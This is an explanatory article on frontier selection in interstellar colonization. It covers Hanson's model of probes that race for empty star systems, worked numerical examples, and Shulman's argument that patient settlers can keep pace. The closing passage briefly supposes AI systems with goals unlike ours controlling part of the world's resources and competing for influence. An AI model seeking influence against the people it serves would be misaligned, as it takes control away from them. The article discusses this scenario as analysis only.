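# Selection for the fastest expanders in interstellar colonization

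## What an interstellar frontier is and how selection could act on it

Interstellar colonization is the spread of a civilization from its home star to other stars. Nobody has done it, so its study is theoretical. Astronomers took it up mainly to ask why no aliens have reached Earth. Economists and philosophers have since asked what kind of settlers would come to hold most of the territory. One answer is that settlers who put more into speed and reproduction would claim the empty stars first and so make up the entire leading edge. The economist Robin Hanson modeled this idea formally in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), and most later discussion starts from his model.

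Hanson describes space as nearly empty apart from scattered oases, which are concentrated sources of matter and energy, such as star systems. The frontier is the leading edge of settlement, and every oasis beyond it is still unclaimed.

### The cycle of a probe

The settlers need not be people. Olson (2022) notes in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* that carrying human bodies between galaxies would take enormous resources, while a craft could carry the information needed to rebuild bodies or minds on arrival. The usual vehicle in this literature is a self-replicating probe, which Hanson calls a seed. It lands, builds industry from local matter and launches copies of itself.

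A probe must first survive a long flight, and many may not. Internal parts fail, and at high speed a dust grain or a cosmic ray can do serious damage, so a colony may have to launch many probes for one to arrive. Drake (1985) reviewed proposed obstacles to interstellar travel, including undiscovered particles about a centimetre across that could destroy a craft moving at a few per cent of light speed, but he added that studies of meteors do not support the idea.

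Next the probe has to brake and land. In Hanson's model, it must commit to one oasis with imperfect information about which oases others have already taken, and if the attempt fails, it is too weak to try another. After landing, the colony turns local matter into power plants and factories, and its resources grow the longer it stays. At some point it uses them to launch new probes, which repeat the cycle.

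One generation runs from a probe's landing to the landing of the probes launched from that oasis. Hanson writes its length as

T = s + δ + x/v

where s is the time from landing to launch, δ the delay in stopping at the new oasis, x the distance flown and v the speed of flight. Frontier speed is then x/T, the distance gained per generation divided by the generation's whole length. It is always lower than v, because a lineage makes no progress while it builds.

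Michael Hart argued in 1975 that ships flying at a tenth of light speed would cross the Galaxy in under a million years. Newman and Sagan (1978), in *Galactic Civilizations*, replied that he had confused the speed of a spacecraft with the speed of a colonization front. They gave a historical example in which Phoenicians settled Carthage, Carthaginians settled Iberian ports, Iberians reached America, and the United States explored the solar system. At each step, centuries or millennia passed before the colony could send out its own expeditions.

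### Two lineages with the same engines

An example with invented numbers shows how much building time can matter. Two lineages, each made up of a founding probe and all its descendants, travel in hops of 10 light-years at half the speed of light. Each flight therefore lasts 20 years, and braking takes no time. One lineage builds for 30 years at every oasis and the other for 20.

The slower builders need 50 years per generation and advance 10 light-years in that time, a speed of 0.20c, where c is the speed of light. The faster builders need 40 years and advance at 0.25c. After 200 years, the faster lineage has made five hops and the slower one four. After 100,000 years, the faster lineage has covered 25,000 light-years and the slower one 20,000. If the slower lineage is travelling in the same direction, it will find the oases in the 5,000 light-years between them already occupied.

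Better engines alone could not bring the slow builders' expansion up to 0.25c. If they still built for 30 years, they would have to cut the flight from 20 years to 10. Over 10 light-years, that means flying at the speed of light, which no craft with mass can do. Quick reproduction therefore matters as well as fast flight, and over short hops it can matter more.

The advantage shrinks as the hops lengthen. With hops of 100 light-years, the same two lineages would advance at about 0.43c and 0.45c. A hop of 2.5 million light-years would take five million years of flight, so a ten-year difference in building time would hardly matter.

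### Distances, and where they end

In the real universe, settlers could spread through a galaxy in many short hops but would need a few immense ones to reach other galaxies. Proxima Centauri, the nearest star after the Sun, is 4.24 light-years away. The nearest large galaxy is 2.52 million light-years away, according to the magazine Lightspeed, or about 600,000 times as far. Nothing travels faster than light, and even at a fifth of that speed, the nearest star is twenty years away, according to *Did time begin?* (2007).

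Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, describes the limits on how far a civilization could travel. A craft needs about 0.2 per cent of light speed to leave the Milky Way from Earth's location. The Milky Way belongs to the Local Group, some 55 galaxies that gravity holds together. Beyond the Local Group, space is expanding, and the expansion is accelerating. Distant galaxies therefore recede from a traveller faster and faster, and even light sent today will never reach those past a certain distance.

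That distance is the reachability horizon. Ord puts it at 16.5 billion light-years and estimates that about 20 billion galaxies lie inside it. Cosmologists call it the event horizon, and according to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), it exists only in a universe whose expansion accelerates. If the acceleration does not last, there might be no such limit. A civilization whose craft average a tenth of light speed can travel only a tenth of the way to the horizon, and so can reach only a thousandth of the volume inside it.

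About three galaxies also become unreachable every year, and in roughly 150 billion years the Local Group will be cut off from everything else. Ord calculates that a civilization that waited a million years before setting out would lose only about 0.02 per cent of what it could otherwise reach, and he thinks a small gain in safety or in the speed of its craft would justify the delay. A civilization with no rivals thus has little reason to hurry, but a lineage that waited a million years while a competitor advanced at 0.25c would start 250,000 light-years behind.

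### When selection can act

Frontier selection is the process by which heritable differences in frontier speed determine which lineages remain at the leading edge. Like natural selection among organisms, it requires variation, inheritance, differences in success caused by that variation, and enough generations for those differences to add up.

Variation could come from several founding groups with different aims, or from changes that build up within one group. Hanson's argument requires "sufficient diversity or mutability" in what colonists value. It also requires colonies to be autonomous, because a colony's preference for launching early doesn't affect the frontier if someone else sets its launch date.

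Whether a lineage's speed is inherited depends on its cause. If the quick builders in the example take 20 years because their instructions tell them to launch early, their descendants will be quick too, but if they just happened to land somewhere rich in metals, the advantage ends with the next landing. Selection therefore depends on copying fidelity, the chance that a probe's goals and instructions pass unchanged to its copies. A fast lineage soon loses the instructions that make it fast if fidelity is too low. When fidelity is perfect and all probes descend from one design, there may be no variation for selection to act on.

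Olson observes that a wave of settlement would continue even if values drifted over cosmic time, as long as the settlers of each new galaxy had some reason of their own to settle the next. A frontier can therefore keep moving for billions of years without favouring any particular lineage. Selection for speed occurs only if new settlements inherit the speed of the ones that founded them.

For selection to favour speed, faster expanders must also gain more territory. Hanson assumes that the first probe to land at an oasis keeps it, because property rights in empty oases seem very hard to enforce against craft moving at a substantial fraction of light speed. He leaves aside differences in the resources needed to defend an oasis. The assumption matters a good deal, because if slower but stronger settlers could easily evict the first arrivals, arriving early would be much less valuable and selection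 might favour strength.

The number of generations depends on the length of the hops. In *Space races* (2018), Anders Sandberg contrasts Hanson's model, in which short hops produce many generations and give evolutionary pressure time to work, with his own model of long-range launches, which involves few generations. Crossing a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide in hops of 10 light-years takes 10,000 generations, while a direct flight to the next large galaxy takes one. Hanson's model also requires a wave of settlement to travel a long way before it meets a wave from another origin, because otherwise the expansion ends before selection can favor the fastest expanders.

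### Racing without a racer

This process works even if no one wants to race. Suppose the quick builders launch after 20 years out of religious custom and have never heard of the slow builders. After 100,000 years, only the quick builders will be at the frontier. They would seem intent on speed to an observer who looked only there and didn't see the slow builders left behind.

A planned race instead begins when a planner foresees that rivals may take the empty stars and decides to get there first. The planner chooses its launch dates and engines accordingly. It can also agree with its rivals to slow down, or race for the stars while meaning to use them for something else later. Under selection, a lineage that slows down loses its place at the frontier, which keeps advancing as fast as before.

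Selection and planning can operate together. Hanson's colonists choose strategically how long to stay and how far to fly, and selection determines which preferences guide those choices. Ten years later, Hanson (2008) argued that the balance between selection and planning depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during what he called a crucial era. Biologists can predict much about organisms from hard physical limits and selection because organisms coordinate little when they compete on large scales. Where coordination is strong, predictions have to start from what the coordinators want.

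### The singleton

The extreme case of coordination is a singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including who gets which territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or a sufficiently powerful superintelligent machine. Bostrom also counts a population whose members have all converged on the same values. In other singletons, members may pursue very different goals, as citizens of a liberal state do.

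A singleton might be able to prevent frontier selection by removing the conditions it requires. It can assign oases in advance, so that arriving early brings no advantage. It can also stop colonies from deciding when to launch, or keep them from varying. Bostrom lists avoiding a colonization race among a singleton's advantages, citing Hanson's model, and adds that a singleton could reshape its population's fitness function, the rule that determines which traits spread.

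Bostrom's definition of a singleton is hard to meet among the stars. A world government would not count as one, he writes, if independent space colonies or alien civilizations lay within reach of Earth. A government that completely controls one planet may therefore lose its singleton status by sending out probes it cannot supervise, because they could establish independent colonies. Whether they do depends on how reliably they follow their instructions when new orders take years to arrive.

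### Where the argument came from

The idea of frontier selection grew out of the debate over why we see no aliens. The physicist Enrico Fermi is supposed to have asked at Los Alamos in the 1940s where they all were. Hart sharpened the question in a 1975 paper, arguing that if the Galaxy held other civilizations, some would have colonized it by now, yet Earth shows no sign of a visit.

Newman and Sagan replied that the front would be slow because any lasting society must keep its population growth low. At 2 per cent growth a year, they noted, even colonization at the speed of light would give only about 500 years of relief before every habitable planet in the settled volume was as crowded as Earth. If local populations grew up to a ceiling, a front from the nearest civilization would have reached Earth only if that civilization had lasted more than 30 million years. With zero population growth,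 the figure was 13 billion years. By contrast, in a later model summarized by Astrobiology.com, which also allows for the motion of the stars, settlers could readily fill the Milky Way under conservative assumptions about ship speeds and launch rates.

The crowding argument applies only to the settled interior, where growth must stop because the room has run out. Probes at the frontier still have empty oases ahead of them.

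In a 1983 passage that Hanson quotes at length, Sagan and Newman argued that aggressive civilizations destroy themselves soon after they invent apocalyptic weapons, so the only societies that last long enough to colonize much of the Galaxy are those least inclined to imperialism. This is also a selection argument, but it points the opposite way from Hanson's. It concerns which civilizations survive at home before they spread. For the same restraint to limit later expansion, it would have to apply, in their words, "with very high precision, to every state and every individual". Hanson denies this because he assumes that values can change, and among thousands of independent colonies a few exceptions might be enough to determine how fast the frontier expands.

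The sociologist William Bainbridge supplied a mechanism for such exceptions in *Computer simulation of cultural drift* (1984), which modelled colonies whose cultures changed at random in matters of little practical importance. The simulated civilizations were highly irregular in shape, left habitable worlds near home unsettled and expanded more slowly than models without drift had predicted. Hanson cites the simulation for a different lesson, that selection effects appear even across relatively small interstellar distances. Drift of this kind provides variation, but it also appears to slow expansion.

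Hanson credits Carl Feynman, who commented on his drafts, with the step from these pieces to a theory. Feynman had remarked that a selection effect might determine how colonists at the frontier behave in the long run. Hanson announced the resulting paper on a mailing list in March 1998. In it, he took an economist's approach to the astronomers' problem. He assumed that only the fastest sustainable strategy can stay at the leading edge, and asked what that strategy looks like.

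## The case that an open race favours settlers who spend everything on expansion

Hanson concludes that colonies at the leading edge put everything they have into the next launch. A lineage that keeps back part of its resources takes a little longer to build as many probes, and over thousands of generations even a small delay makes it fall behind the frontier. Hanson worked out the mathematics in 1998, and in his book chapter *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) he described how our descendants might live at such a frontier a million years from now.

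### What Hanson assumes

Each empty oasis goes to the first probe that lands on it. Any other rule would be hard to enforce because the resources needed to catch a violator grow roughly exponentially with the violator's lead, as Hanson told the programmer Wei Dai in a 1998 mailing-list exchange. Hanson argues in the 2008 chapter that once an oasis is even moderately developed, it can defend itself with far fewer resources than an invader would need to take it. Long-range weapons might destroy an oasis easily, but the attacker would not gain its resources. A lineage can therefore expand only by reaching empty oases first.

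Hanson assumes that technology has stopped improving and that everyone has roughly the same technology, partly because he sees no other way to say anything about the distant future. The world economy has been doubling about every fifteen years, and he thinks past accelerations suggest it might one day double every two weeks. Nobody can foresee the inventions of even a few such doublings, so he supposes that our descendants have long since run into hard physical limits. The assumption also gives selection time to work, because the same practice can go on winning if technology stands still. Guive Assadi, a researcher on AI governance, points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that rapid technological change keeps shifting which practices are advantageous, so none of them has time to take over.

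No probe can reliably cross a million light-years in one trip, so the quickest way to travel far is to stop often and rebuild. Each stopping place, or oasis, holds a limited stock of quickly usable resources, and developing neighbouring oases together brings little extra gain, so a small lineage is at no great disadvantage to a large one.

Selection needs variation, inheritance and many generations, but the variation can be small at the start. He thinks one or two founders who would sacrifice anything to win the race would be enough, if the competition lasts long enough.

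Hanson (2000) argued on a mailing list that intelligence and compassion do not stop a race among settlers who cannot hold one another to an agreement. He was replying to the objection that settlers might foresee where the race leads and dislike it. He compared them to firms in a cartel, which all gain from high prices but can each gain by secretly undercutting the others.

### The fastest pace a lineage can keep up

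Let R(s) be the resources that a colony has after building for s years, less the fixed cost of a launch site. If each probe costs C, the colony can launch R/C of them. Let A be the number of probes that must set out for one, on average, to survive the flight. A rises with the distance x. The average number of survivors per colony is then

G = R(s) / (C × A(x))

Hanson calls the average number of new colonies each colony founds its generational growth, or G. If G is 2, each colony at the leading edge founds two more, as long as the oases ahead are empty. If G is one half, the number of colonies in the lineage halves every generation, and the lineage soon dies out.

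To keep the algebra short, he now counts braking time as part of s, so that T = s + x/v. The leading edge then belongs to whoever solves this problem:

maximize x/T, subject to G ≥ 1

Colonies choose how long to build, how far to send their probes, and how fast and tough to make them. The condition on G rules out fast strategies that cannot be sustained.

The best strategy has G exactly equal to 1, meaning one survivor per colony. Suppose a lineage could stay at the leading edge and still double its numbers each generation. Part of it could then launch slightly earlier, or aim slightly farther, and still have more than one survivor per colony. They would pull ahead and fill the oases beyond, leaving their relatives behind the leading edge. This repeats until the lineages at the front have put all their spare growth into speed.

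On average, then, one probe from each oasis survives to settle another, no matter how many it launches. Hanson compares this to a plant that scatters thousands of seeds, of which an average of one survives to scatter its own. He does not know whether a colony would launch ten probes or ten trillion.

Two rates determine when to launch and how far to fly. One is the colony's growth rate in the year of launch, and the other is the rate at which probes die per light-year at the end of the flight. At the optimum,

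s/x = (death rate per light-year) / (growth rate per year)

Dangerous space therefore means more building per light-year, and fertile oases mean less.

If the death rate is the same all along the route, a colony never gains by launching before its growth has begun to slow. Each hop requires a new set of probes, so a few long hops use fewer resources than many short ones. A colony still growing at full speed therefore does better to keep building and make a longer hop. Hanson infers that if the first settlers followed the strategies that selection will eventually favour, they would not leave our solar system in earnest until economic growth, which has so far tended to accelerate, had begun to slow.

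### A worked example

Hanson leaves his functions general, so the numbers here are invented. In this example, a colony starts with one unit of resources and has R = exp(√s) units after s years. Its growth rate falls to 10 per cent a year after 25 years and 5 per cent after a century. A probe takes 1,000 units to build and flies at half the speed of light.

Let A = exp(x/5), which means that about 18 per cent of the remaining probes are lost in each light-year. An exponential is reasonable because, if the risk is constant along the path, a probe's chance of survival shrinks by the same factor in each light-year. In *Space races*, Sandberg derives this form from collisions with dust.

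Setting G = 1 and taking logarithms gives

√s = ln 1,000 + x/5, or x = 5 × (√s − 6.91)

Flight takes two years per light-year whatever the length of the hop, so the fastest strategy is the one with the fewest years of building per light-year, s/x. This ratio is smallest when √s = 2 × ln 1,000, or about 13.8. The colony then builds for 191 years, reaches a million units, and launches 1,000 probes on a hop of 34.5 light-years, which one in a thousand survives. The flight takes 69 years, so a full generation lasts 260 years and the frontier advances at 0.133c.

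Building for much less or much more time slows the frontier. A colony that launches after 100 years can send only 22 probes, enough for one to survive a trip of about 15 light-years, and the frontier advances at 0.118c. A colony that waits 400 years can launch some 485,000 probes and reach 65 light-years, but the frontier still advances at only 0.123c.

In the same example, lineages that stray from G = 1 either fall behind or dwindle. If the hop stays at 34.5 light-years and each colony builds for 210 years before launching, nearly two probes survive per colony, but the lineage advances at only 0.124c. If each colony launches after 175 years, the lineage advances at 0.141c and pulls ahead, but only 0.56 probes survive per colony. After ten generations, fewer than three colonies remain for every thousand at the start.

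### What other spending costs

Suppose a lineage sets aside a fixed share of its resources at each launch for something other than expansion, such as art, comfort or research. It then chooses the best building time and hop length for what is left.

| Share set aside | Years of building | Hop (light-years) | Frontier speed | Lag after 100,000 years (light-years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 34.5 | 0.1329c | – |
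| 1% | 191 | 34.6 | 0.1327c | 14 |
| 10% | 197 | 35.1 | 0.1314c | 147 |
| 50% | 231 | 38.0 | 0.1238c | 912 |
| 90% | 339 | 46.1 | 0.1067c | 2,613 |

Setting aside a tenth of all resources for uses other than expansion lowers frontier speed by about 1.1 per cent, and setting aside nine tenths lowers it by about 20 per cent. These losses are small because a colony can grow back what it gave up. At its launch growth rate of 3.6 per cent a year, it needs about three more years to replace a tenth of its resources, a short delay in a generation of 260 years. For small shares, the fractional loss of speed is roughly the share set aside divided by the product of the growth rate at launch and the length of a generation. That product is about 9.4 here, so the percentage loss of speed is about a ninth of the percentage of resources set aside. If colonies grew more slowly at launch and generations did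 not lengthen, other spending would reduce speed more.

Even so, a small loss is enough for selection if the race is long. The lineage that sets aside a tenth is one hop behind after about 23,500 years, or 90 generations. By the time the leaders have crossed 100,000 light-years, roughly the width of the Galaxy, this lineage is about 1,100 light-years behind them. A lineage that sets aside 1 per cent is about three hops behind at that point.

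The real gap would probably be wider, because in the table every lineage has empty oases to settle. A lineage that has fallen a hop behind arrives where others have already landed and has to search for what they left. This slows its growth, so it falls behind faster.

The settlers left in front are those that spend everything on further expansion. Carl Shulman calls such settlers locusts on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium (2012), where he asks how large their advantage over other settlers would really be. Assadi classes the outcome as an evolutionary future, meaning one that competition brings about and that almost nobody would have chosen. He suggests that goals other than reproduction might disappear in such a future, as useless organs do in animals.

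### Why toughness is worth so much

Colonies also choose how tough to make their probes, and Hanson finds that they would accept far fewer probes in exchange for tougher ones. By his calculation, a trillion plain probes are worth as much as a million that are twice as tough, or a thousand that are four times as tough.

Survival rates multiply along the route, so if one plain probe in a trillion survives the whole flight, one in a million survives each half. A probe that is twice as tough dies at half the rate per light-year, so its chance of surviving the whole flight is the same as a plain probe's chance of surviving half of it, one in a million. A colony can therefore send a million of the tougher probes in place of a trillion plain ones. Anything else that halves the death rate along the whole route has the same value.

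In the worked example, doubling toughness raises the chance of surviving a hop of 34.5 light-years from one in 1,000 to about one in 32. With the same launch date and hop length, the colony could then spend about 32 times as much on each probe and still have one survivor. If tougher probes took no more resources to build than plain ones, the best hop would double to 69 light-years and the frontier would advance at 0.21c instead of 0.133c. Better engines would help much less. Even if probes could fly at the speed of light, with no extra resources and no extra deaths, the frontier would advance at only 0.153c, because colonies spend most of each generation building.

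### Life at the leading edge

Hanson expects life at the leading edge to be "hardscrapple", meaning tough and without luxuries, and as hard as the lives of most wild animals or of people living at subsistence. Colonies there grow as fast as they can and ignore what happens to the oasis after the launch. Probes fly as fast as they reliably can, without regard for the state of the space they pass through. Hanson still thinks these settlers could find value and happiness in their lives, which would seem normal to them.

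Colonies at the front choose similar oases, stay for similar periods and launch similar probes, because they all have access to the same technology and slower methods have dropped out. Hanson imagines that they might still build group identities around the small remaining differences, and argue over whether a lineage is ahead through skill or luck.

The settlers favoured by an open race accept enormous losses, as long as the losses are independent of one another. A lineage with many colonies spread along the front can survive losing almost every probe it launches, because bad luck in one place is offset by good luck elsewhere. Hanson expects settlers to be more cautious about dangers that threaten a whole region at once, because those losses do not average out.

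The strategy also depends on where colonies are expanding. On a front that curves outward, each generation has a larger area to fill than the last, so colonies build for longer and send slower probes, more than one of which survives. Outside the galaxy, useful oases probably decrease more than the dangers of flight do, so expansion has to slow down. Colonies near the edge of the galaxy would store resources for the crossing, and dwarf galaxies would become valuable places to restock.

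### Falling behind

Most lineages at the front do not stay there, even if their strategy is perfect. Each oasis produces one surviving probe on average, but the number varies widely by chance. In the worked example, a colony that launches 1,000 probes, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving, has a 37 per cent chance of losing them all. Probes also land early or late, and small delays add up over the generations.

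Settlers who fall behind find more and more oases occupied. Hanson calculates that if they still wanted their descendants to be as near the front as possible, each generation would build for longer before launching than the one before. If a colony launches a year late, every later landing in its line of descent is also a year late and takes place in more crowded space. Early generations have more of these landings ahead of them, so they lose more by delaying.

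In the simplest version of the model, with a flat front and probes of fixed toughness, later generations also launch more probes, and slower ones, so they grow in number as they fall farther behind the front. They try more types of oasis and spend more on finding out which are still free. The 2008 chapter adds heavier spending on fighting and defence. Some lineages might also cooperate by keeping outsiders away from the strip of space behind their part of the front and aiming their own probes at different oases.

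If competition has been intense, Hanson expects settlers who have fallen behind to gamble. A probe that flies at a safe, middling speed cannot regain the lead, so they would replace it with one that might fly much faster or much slower. Settlers who gave up easily would leave few descendants near the front.

The death rate in the worked example doesn't work for these crowded regions. Hanson shows that if probes die at the same rate everywhere and settlers care only about average results, a probe always does better by flying on than by landing among competitors, so no probe would ever land. For the model to make sense behind the front, the risk per light-year must rise during a flight, or settlers must care about more than average results.

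It is also unclear why settlers would keep racing once they have no real hope of catching up, since selection at the front no longer acts on them. Hanson answered by comparing them to people trapped in a submarine on the seabed, who would keep trying to escape because evolution gave their ancestors that urge. Blenkinsop (2000), another member of the mailing list, replied that staying still in a submarine is fatal, while settlers can live well where they are. This weakens the analogy. Hanson's conclusion about these regions depends on the racing habit lasting through many generations in which it brings no success.

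### What the wave leaves behind

If the habit lasts, the settled interior is nearly empty, because colonies launch all they can and anyone left behind tries to leave as soon as possible. Hanson compares the frontier to a wildfire that turns the easy kindling to ash but passes over the thick trunks because they burn too slowly.

The colonization wave would use up whatever supports fast growth. Hanson (1999) explained on the mailing list that if probes grew faster on comets than on asteroids, the wave would leave systems with many asteroids and few comets. Starlight and the mass of the stars might survive, because large projects to collect them could take too long to yield a benefit. A few good oases would also remain unoccupied, because once nearly all are taken, a probe's chance of finding a free one is so low that no colony could launch enough probes to make up for it.

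Hanson used this model to explain why the sky looks untouched. A survey of 230 nearby stars like the Sun had found that matter around each one intercepts less than 1 per cent of the star's light. That would be strange if most of the stars had long-established civilizations, but a wave that took only the fast-growing resources and moved on might leave them looking this way. But the observation gives his model little support, because a galaxy that nobody ever colonized would look the same. Hanson himself writes that nothing in astronomy is puzzling if expanding civilizations are extremely rare.

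He therefore listed signs that would distinguish the two cases. A past wave should have left wreckage, such as old mines, launch sites and failed probes. Resources that support the fastest growth should be scarcer than natural processes alone would make them. The wave should also still be moving somewhere, perhaps very far away.

Whether such a rush is wasteful is a separate question. The Homestead Acts, which gave American land to those who settled it, also set off a race, but early arrivals built infrastructure that helped later ones, so it is hard to say whether people came too soon. Hanson called the case of space colonization clearer in a comment thread on his blog, Overcoming Bias. His scenario has little infrastructure and little innovation, so the race seems to make colonization too fast.

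### How much Hanson claims

In the 2008 chapter, Hanson gives at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants, which he considers good for a forecast a million years ahead. He does not present this future as likely, and he offers the analysis as a baseline for comparison even if the assumptions fail badly. In 2008 he still cited the 1998 paper as a working paper.

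The model also does not include real estimates of how fast colonies grow or how often probes die. Hanson (2000) said that he would need better versions of these functions to work out how far a slower wave would trail the first. The functions also affect how much speed a settler loses by spending on other things, but the conclusion that some strategy is fastest and leaves no growth to spare does not depend on them.

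In the conclusion to his 1998 paper, he lists coordination among colonies as a topic for later work, along with property rights and changes in what settlers value. He came to expect that governments would try to control their colonies, but in a later post, *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, he wrote that a single lasting failure could undo all their other successes.

Hanson's analysis leaves out slower waves, which he calls perhaps its most serious omission. Settlers with other priorities could follow the first wave and live on the resources it had no time to use. They might descend from frontier colonists whose values had changed, but Hanson thought they would more likely come from the original home system. He calculates that a second wave from the same origin would reach about half the volume of the first if it moved at 79 per cent of the speed. Later waves can safely be left out of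 his predictions only if they are substantially slower than that. In the worked example, settlers who spend nine tenths of everything on other purposes still move at 80 per cent of the leading speed. The poorer resources left to them would slow them further, but they might still be too fast to ignore by Hanson's test.

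## The case that patient settlers can keep pace

Settlers in Hanson's race lose speed when they use resources for other things during the race. They could avoid almost all of that loss by postponing those uses until afterwards. Carl Shulman argued in *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012) that settlers who did this would expand almost exactly as well as settlers who care only about expansion.

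He imagines two advanced civilizations that start colonizing near each other at about the same time in an otherwise empty universe. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich and happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as they can. Eudaimonians who race first and build their happy societies later are patient settlers. Shulman writes that if locusts always ended up with nearly everything, no one could do much to prevent an astronomical waste. But an even split without waste could be half as good as the Eudaimonians having the whole universe.

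### What an instruction adds to a probe

Every self-replicating probe, whatever its makers want, needs star charts, a technical library for building industry out of local matter, and software that can run the whole enterprise. Shulman guesses that this information could come to many exabytes. An instruction to start producing happy lives once the race is over might add one part in a billion, or one gigabyte per exabyte, which is enough for about a thousand long books.

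The engines, fuel, shielding and factory equipment could also outweigh the probe's data storage by several orders of magnitude. Shulman therefore suggests that the instruction might slow a probe by one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light-years, the patient settlers would fall 0.01 light-years behind the locusts, about one four-hundredth of the distance from the Sun to Proxima Centauri.

Diverting resources during the race slows settlers far more than carrying an instruction does. In the worked example of Hanson's model, settlers who set aside a tenth of everything for other purposes lose about 1.1 per cent of their speed. If they start 10 light-years ahead of the locusts, the locusts overtake them after about 900 light-years. With the same head start, settlers who merely carry an instruction would stay ahead for 10 trillion light-years.

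| Speed penalty | Lag after 100,000 light-years | Lag after 10 billion light-years | Travel that uses up a 10-light-year head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1% | 1,100 light-years | 110 million light-years | about 900 light-years |
| One in a billion | 0.0001 light-years | 10 light-years | 10 billion light-years |
| One in a trillion | 0.0000001 light-years | 0.01 light-years | 10 trillion light-years |

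Shulman's figures are guesses, but the argument would hold even if they were far too low. If the true penalty were a thousand times larger, one in a billion, then after 10 billion light-years patient settlers would still be only 10 light-years behind, which is less than one hop in the worked example.

Luck would also outweigh so small a difference. Shulman mentions uneven distances between stars, meteorite impacts and radiation from supernovae. Suppose chance typically moves a lineage forward or back by one light-year per hop. Crossing the Galaxy in hops of 34.5 light-years takes about 2,900 hops, and because good and bad luck partly cancel out, the accumulated effect would typically be about 54 light-years. That far exceeds the distance lost because of the instruction, but it is much less than the 1,100 light-years lost by settlers who divert a tenth of their resources.

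### When to stop racing

Shulman accepts that any speed penalty would be too much if unclaimed resources were endless. After a trillion trillion light-years, a penalty of one part in a trillion would put patient settlers a trillion light-years behind. The faster probes would have surrounded them long before then, perhaps leaving them a sphere billions of light-years across but nothing beyond it.

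The expansion of the universe prevents the locusts from making up a 10-light-year head start. They would have to travel about 600 times as far as the reachability horizon, which Ord puts at 16.5 billion light-years away.

Patient settlers also have a reason to stop racing eventually, because the universe is finite. In Shulman's account, they expand at close to maximum speed until they reach the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then turn to producing welfare. He adds that they could cut back on the most wasteful efforts well before that, because each sacrifice gains less as fewer oases remain unclaimed.

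Suppose a colony could burn up a whole star system to increase by one part in 100 million the number of systems its lineage will eventually claim. If the lineage can expect to claim a billion more systems, burning one gains ten. If it can expect only a million more, burning one gains a hundredth of a system, so a patient settler keeps the system. A locust burns it in both cases because it has no other use for it.

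Colonies far behind the frontier can still affect the race, so it isn't obvious when each should switch away from racing. A radio message sent from 1,000 light-years behind a front moving at 0.133c would reach it in about 1,150 years. Shulman imagines locusts dismantling clusters of galaxies to build telescopes, so they can advise the front on how to travel one part in a trillion faster for a short time. Patient settlers would do such work only while it increased the total resources they could eventually use.

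### Foresight and self-control

In a comment on Shulman's post, Hanson agreed that settlers who control a large part of the initial frontier can end up with a large part of whatever resources remain unburned. But they would first have to compete as aggressively as everyone else, and use an oasis for other things only once it had fallen too far behind to affect the race. He wrote that this takes "a lot of foresight and self-control".

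Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human that patient. People who landed somewhere pleasant after centuries of travel might well decide to stay and enjoy it, but a probe need not have that temptation. Shulman also expects error-correcting codes to preserve this programming as probes copy themselves.

Foresight is harder to supply, because the designers must specify before launch how a colony should recognize that its part in the race is over and what it should do then. Shulman suggests either stating the eventual goal in the probe's instructions or telling the probe to obey later orders, which would travel behind the frontier. The second option would let the home civilization launch early and keep thinking about what it wants, but the probes would need a way to tell genuine orders from a rival's forgeries.

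Another commenter doubted that anyone would build such probes, since their makers would gain nothing personally. Shulman replied that launching the first probes requires huge resources, and that few people would support a project to create locusts. Backers of probes with a later purpose could expect scientific information and a buffer against alien settlers. The probes could even send back materials from within our galaxy, on slow orbits lasting many millions of years.

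The same commenter worried that the race might contain more misery than the later societies could make up for. If probes can feel, each one that runs out of energy might experience something like starvation. Shulman thought this would not change the conclusion much, because probes are mostly propulsion, fuel and shielding, with little room for computation, and the settled worlds would hold far more minds. The commenter became somewhat less pessimistic.

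### The settlers a racing lineage leaves behind

Hanson had already described a less demanding kind of patience in his 2008 chapter. If colonies use everything they have on the race, the settled interior ends up almost empty. But he adds that a lineage can stay competitive for a long time even if it occasionally diverts a tiny fraction of the resources at oases far behind the front. Some colonists might stay after the last launch, give up on the race and develop what is left.

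Colonists who stayed behind would change the interior completely. If a few stayed at every oasis, all the oases would soon be well developed. This would take a little longer if colonists stayed at only some oases, because those settlements would first have to grow and then send probes to the abandoned oases around them.

Selection acts only weakly against colonies that keep their leftover resources after launching probes, because doing so cannot slow the probes already sent. Such a colony gives up only the chance that a later, long-shot launch would have regained the front.

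The few who stay decide what fills the territory, because on Hanson's assumptions the first settlers at an oasis can repel invaders indefinitely. The share of the interior that each kind of settler ends up with is roughly proportional to

(its share of the leading edge) × (the fraction of oases where it leaves settlers behind)

Suppose locusts make up 99 per cent of the front and leave people behind at only one oasis in 10,000, by accident. Patient settlers make up the other 1 per cent and leave some people behind at every second oasis. Multiplying each group's share of the front by the fraction of oases it settles gives 0.000099 for the locusts and 0.005 for the patient settlers, so the patient settlers end up with about 98 per cent of the developed interior.

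These invented numbers are favorable to the patient settlers. If locusts saw filling the interior as further expansion, they would leave settlers behind too, and the patient settlers' advantage would disappear. Starting early also matters, because colonists who settle down sooner can claim more of the deserted oases nearby.

Hanson's result does not favour good values over bad ones. He expects the stay-put strategies to be somewhat arbitrary, because they exist despite selection against them and depend on details of how colonists' behaviour is encoded and varies. Selection within the interior might eventually favour some of these strategies. Hanson's settlers may stay for reasons that nobody intended, unlike Shulman's, who carry an instruction that someone chose.

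### Copying a rival's strategy

Shulman's patient settlers keep up by copying whatever the locusts do, and differ only in what comes afterwards. Mathematicians have a related idea called strategy stealing. In certain games, the second player cannot have a guaranteed way to win, because the first player could adopt it and win instead.

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) applies the name to competition over the long-run future. He supposes that AI systems with goals unlike ours control 1 per cent of the world's resources and people control the rest. The assumption is that for any strategy the AI uses to gain influence, a group of people with similar resources has a counterpart that gains them about as much flexible influence, meaning influence they can decide later how to use. An oasis that a patient settler has claimed but not yet used is an example.

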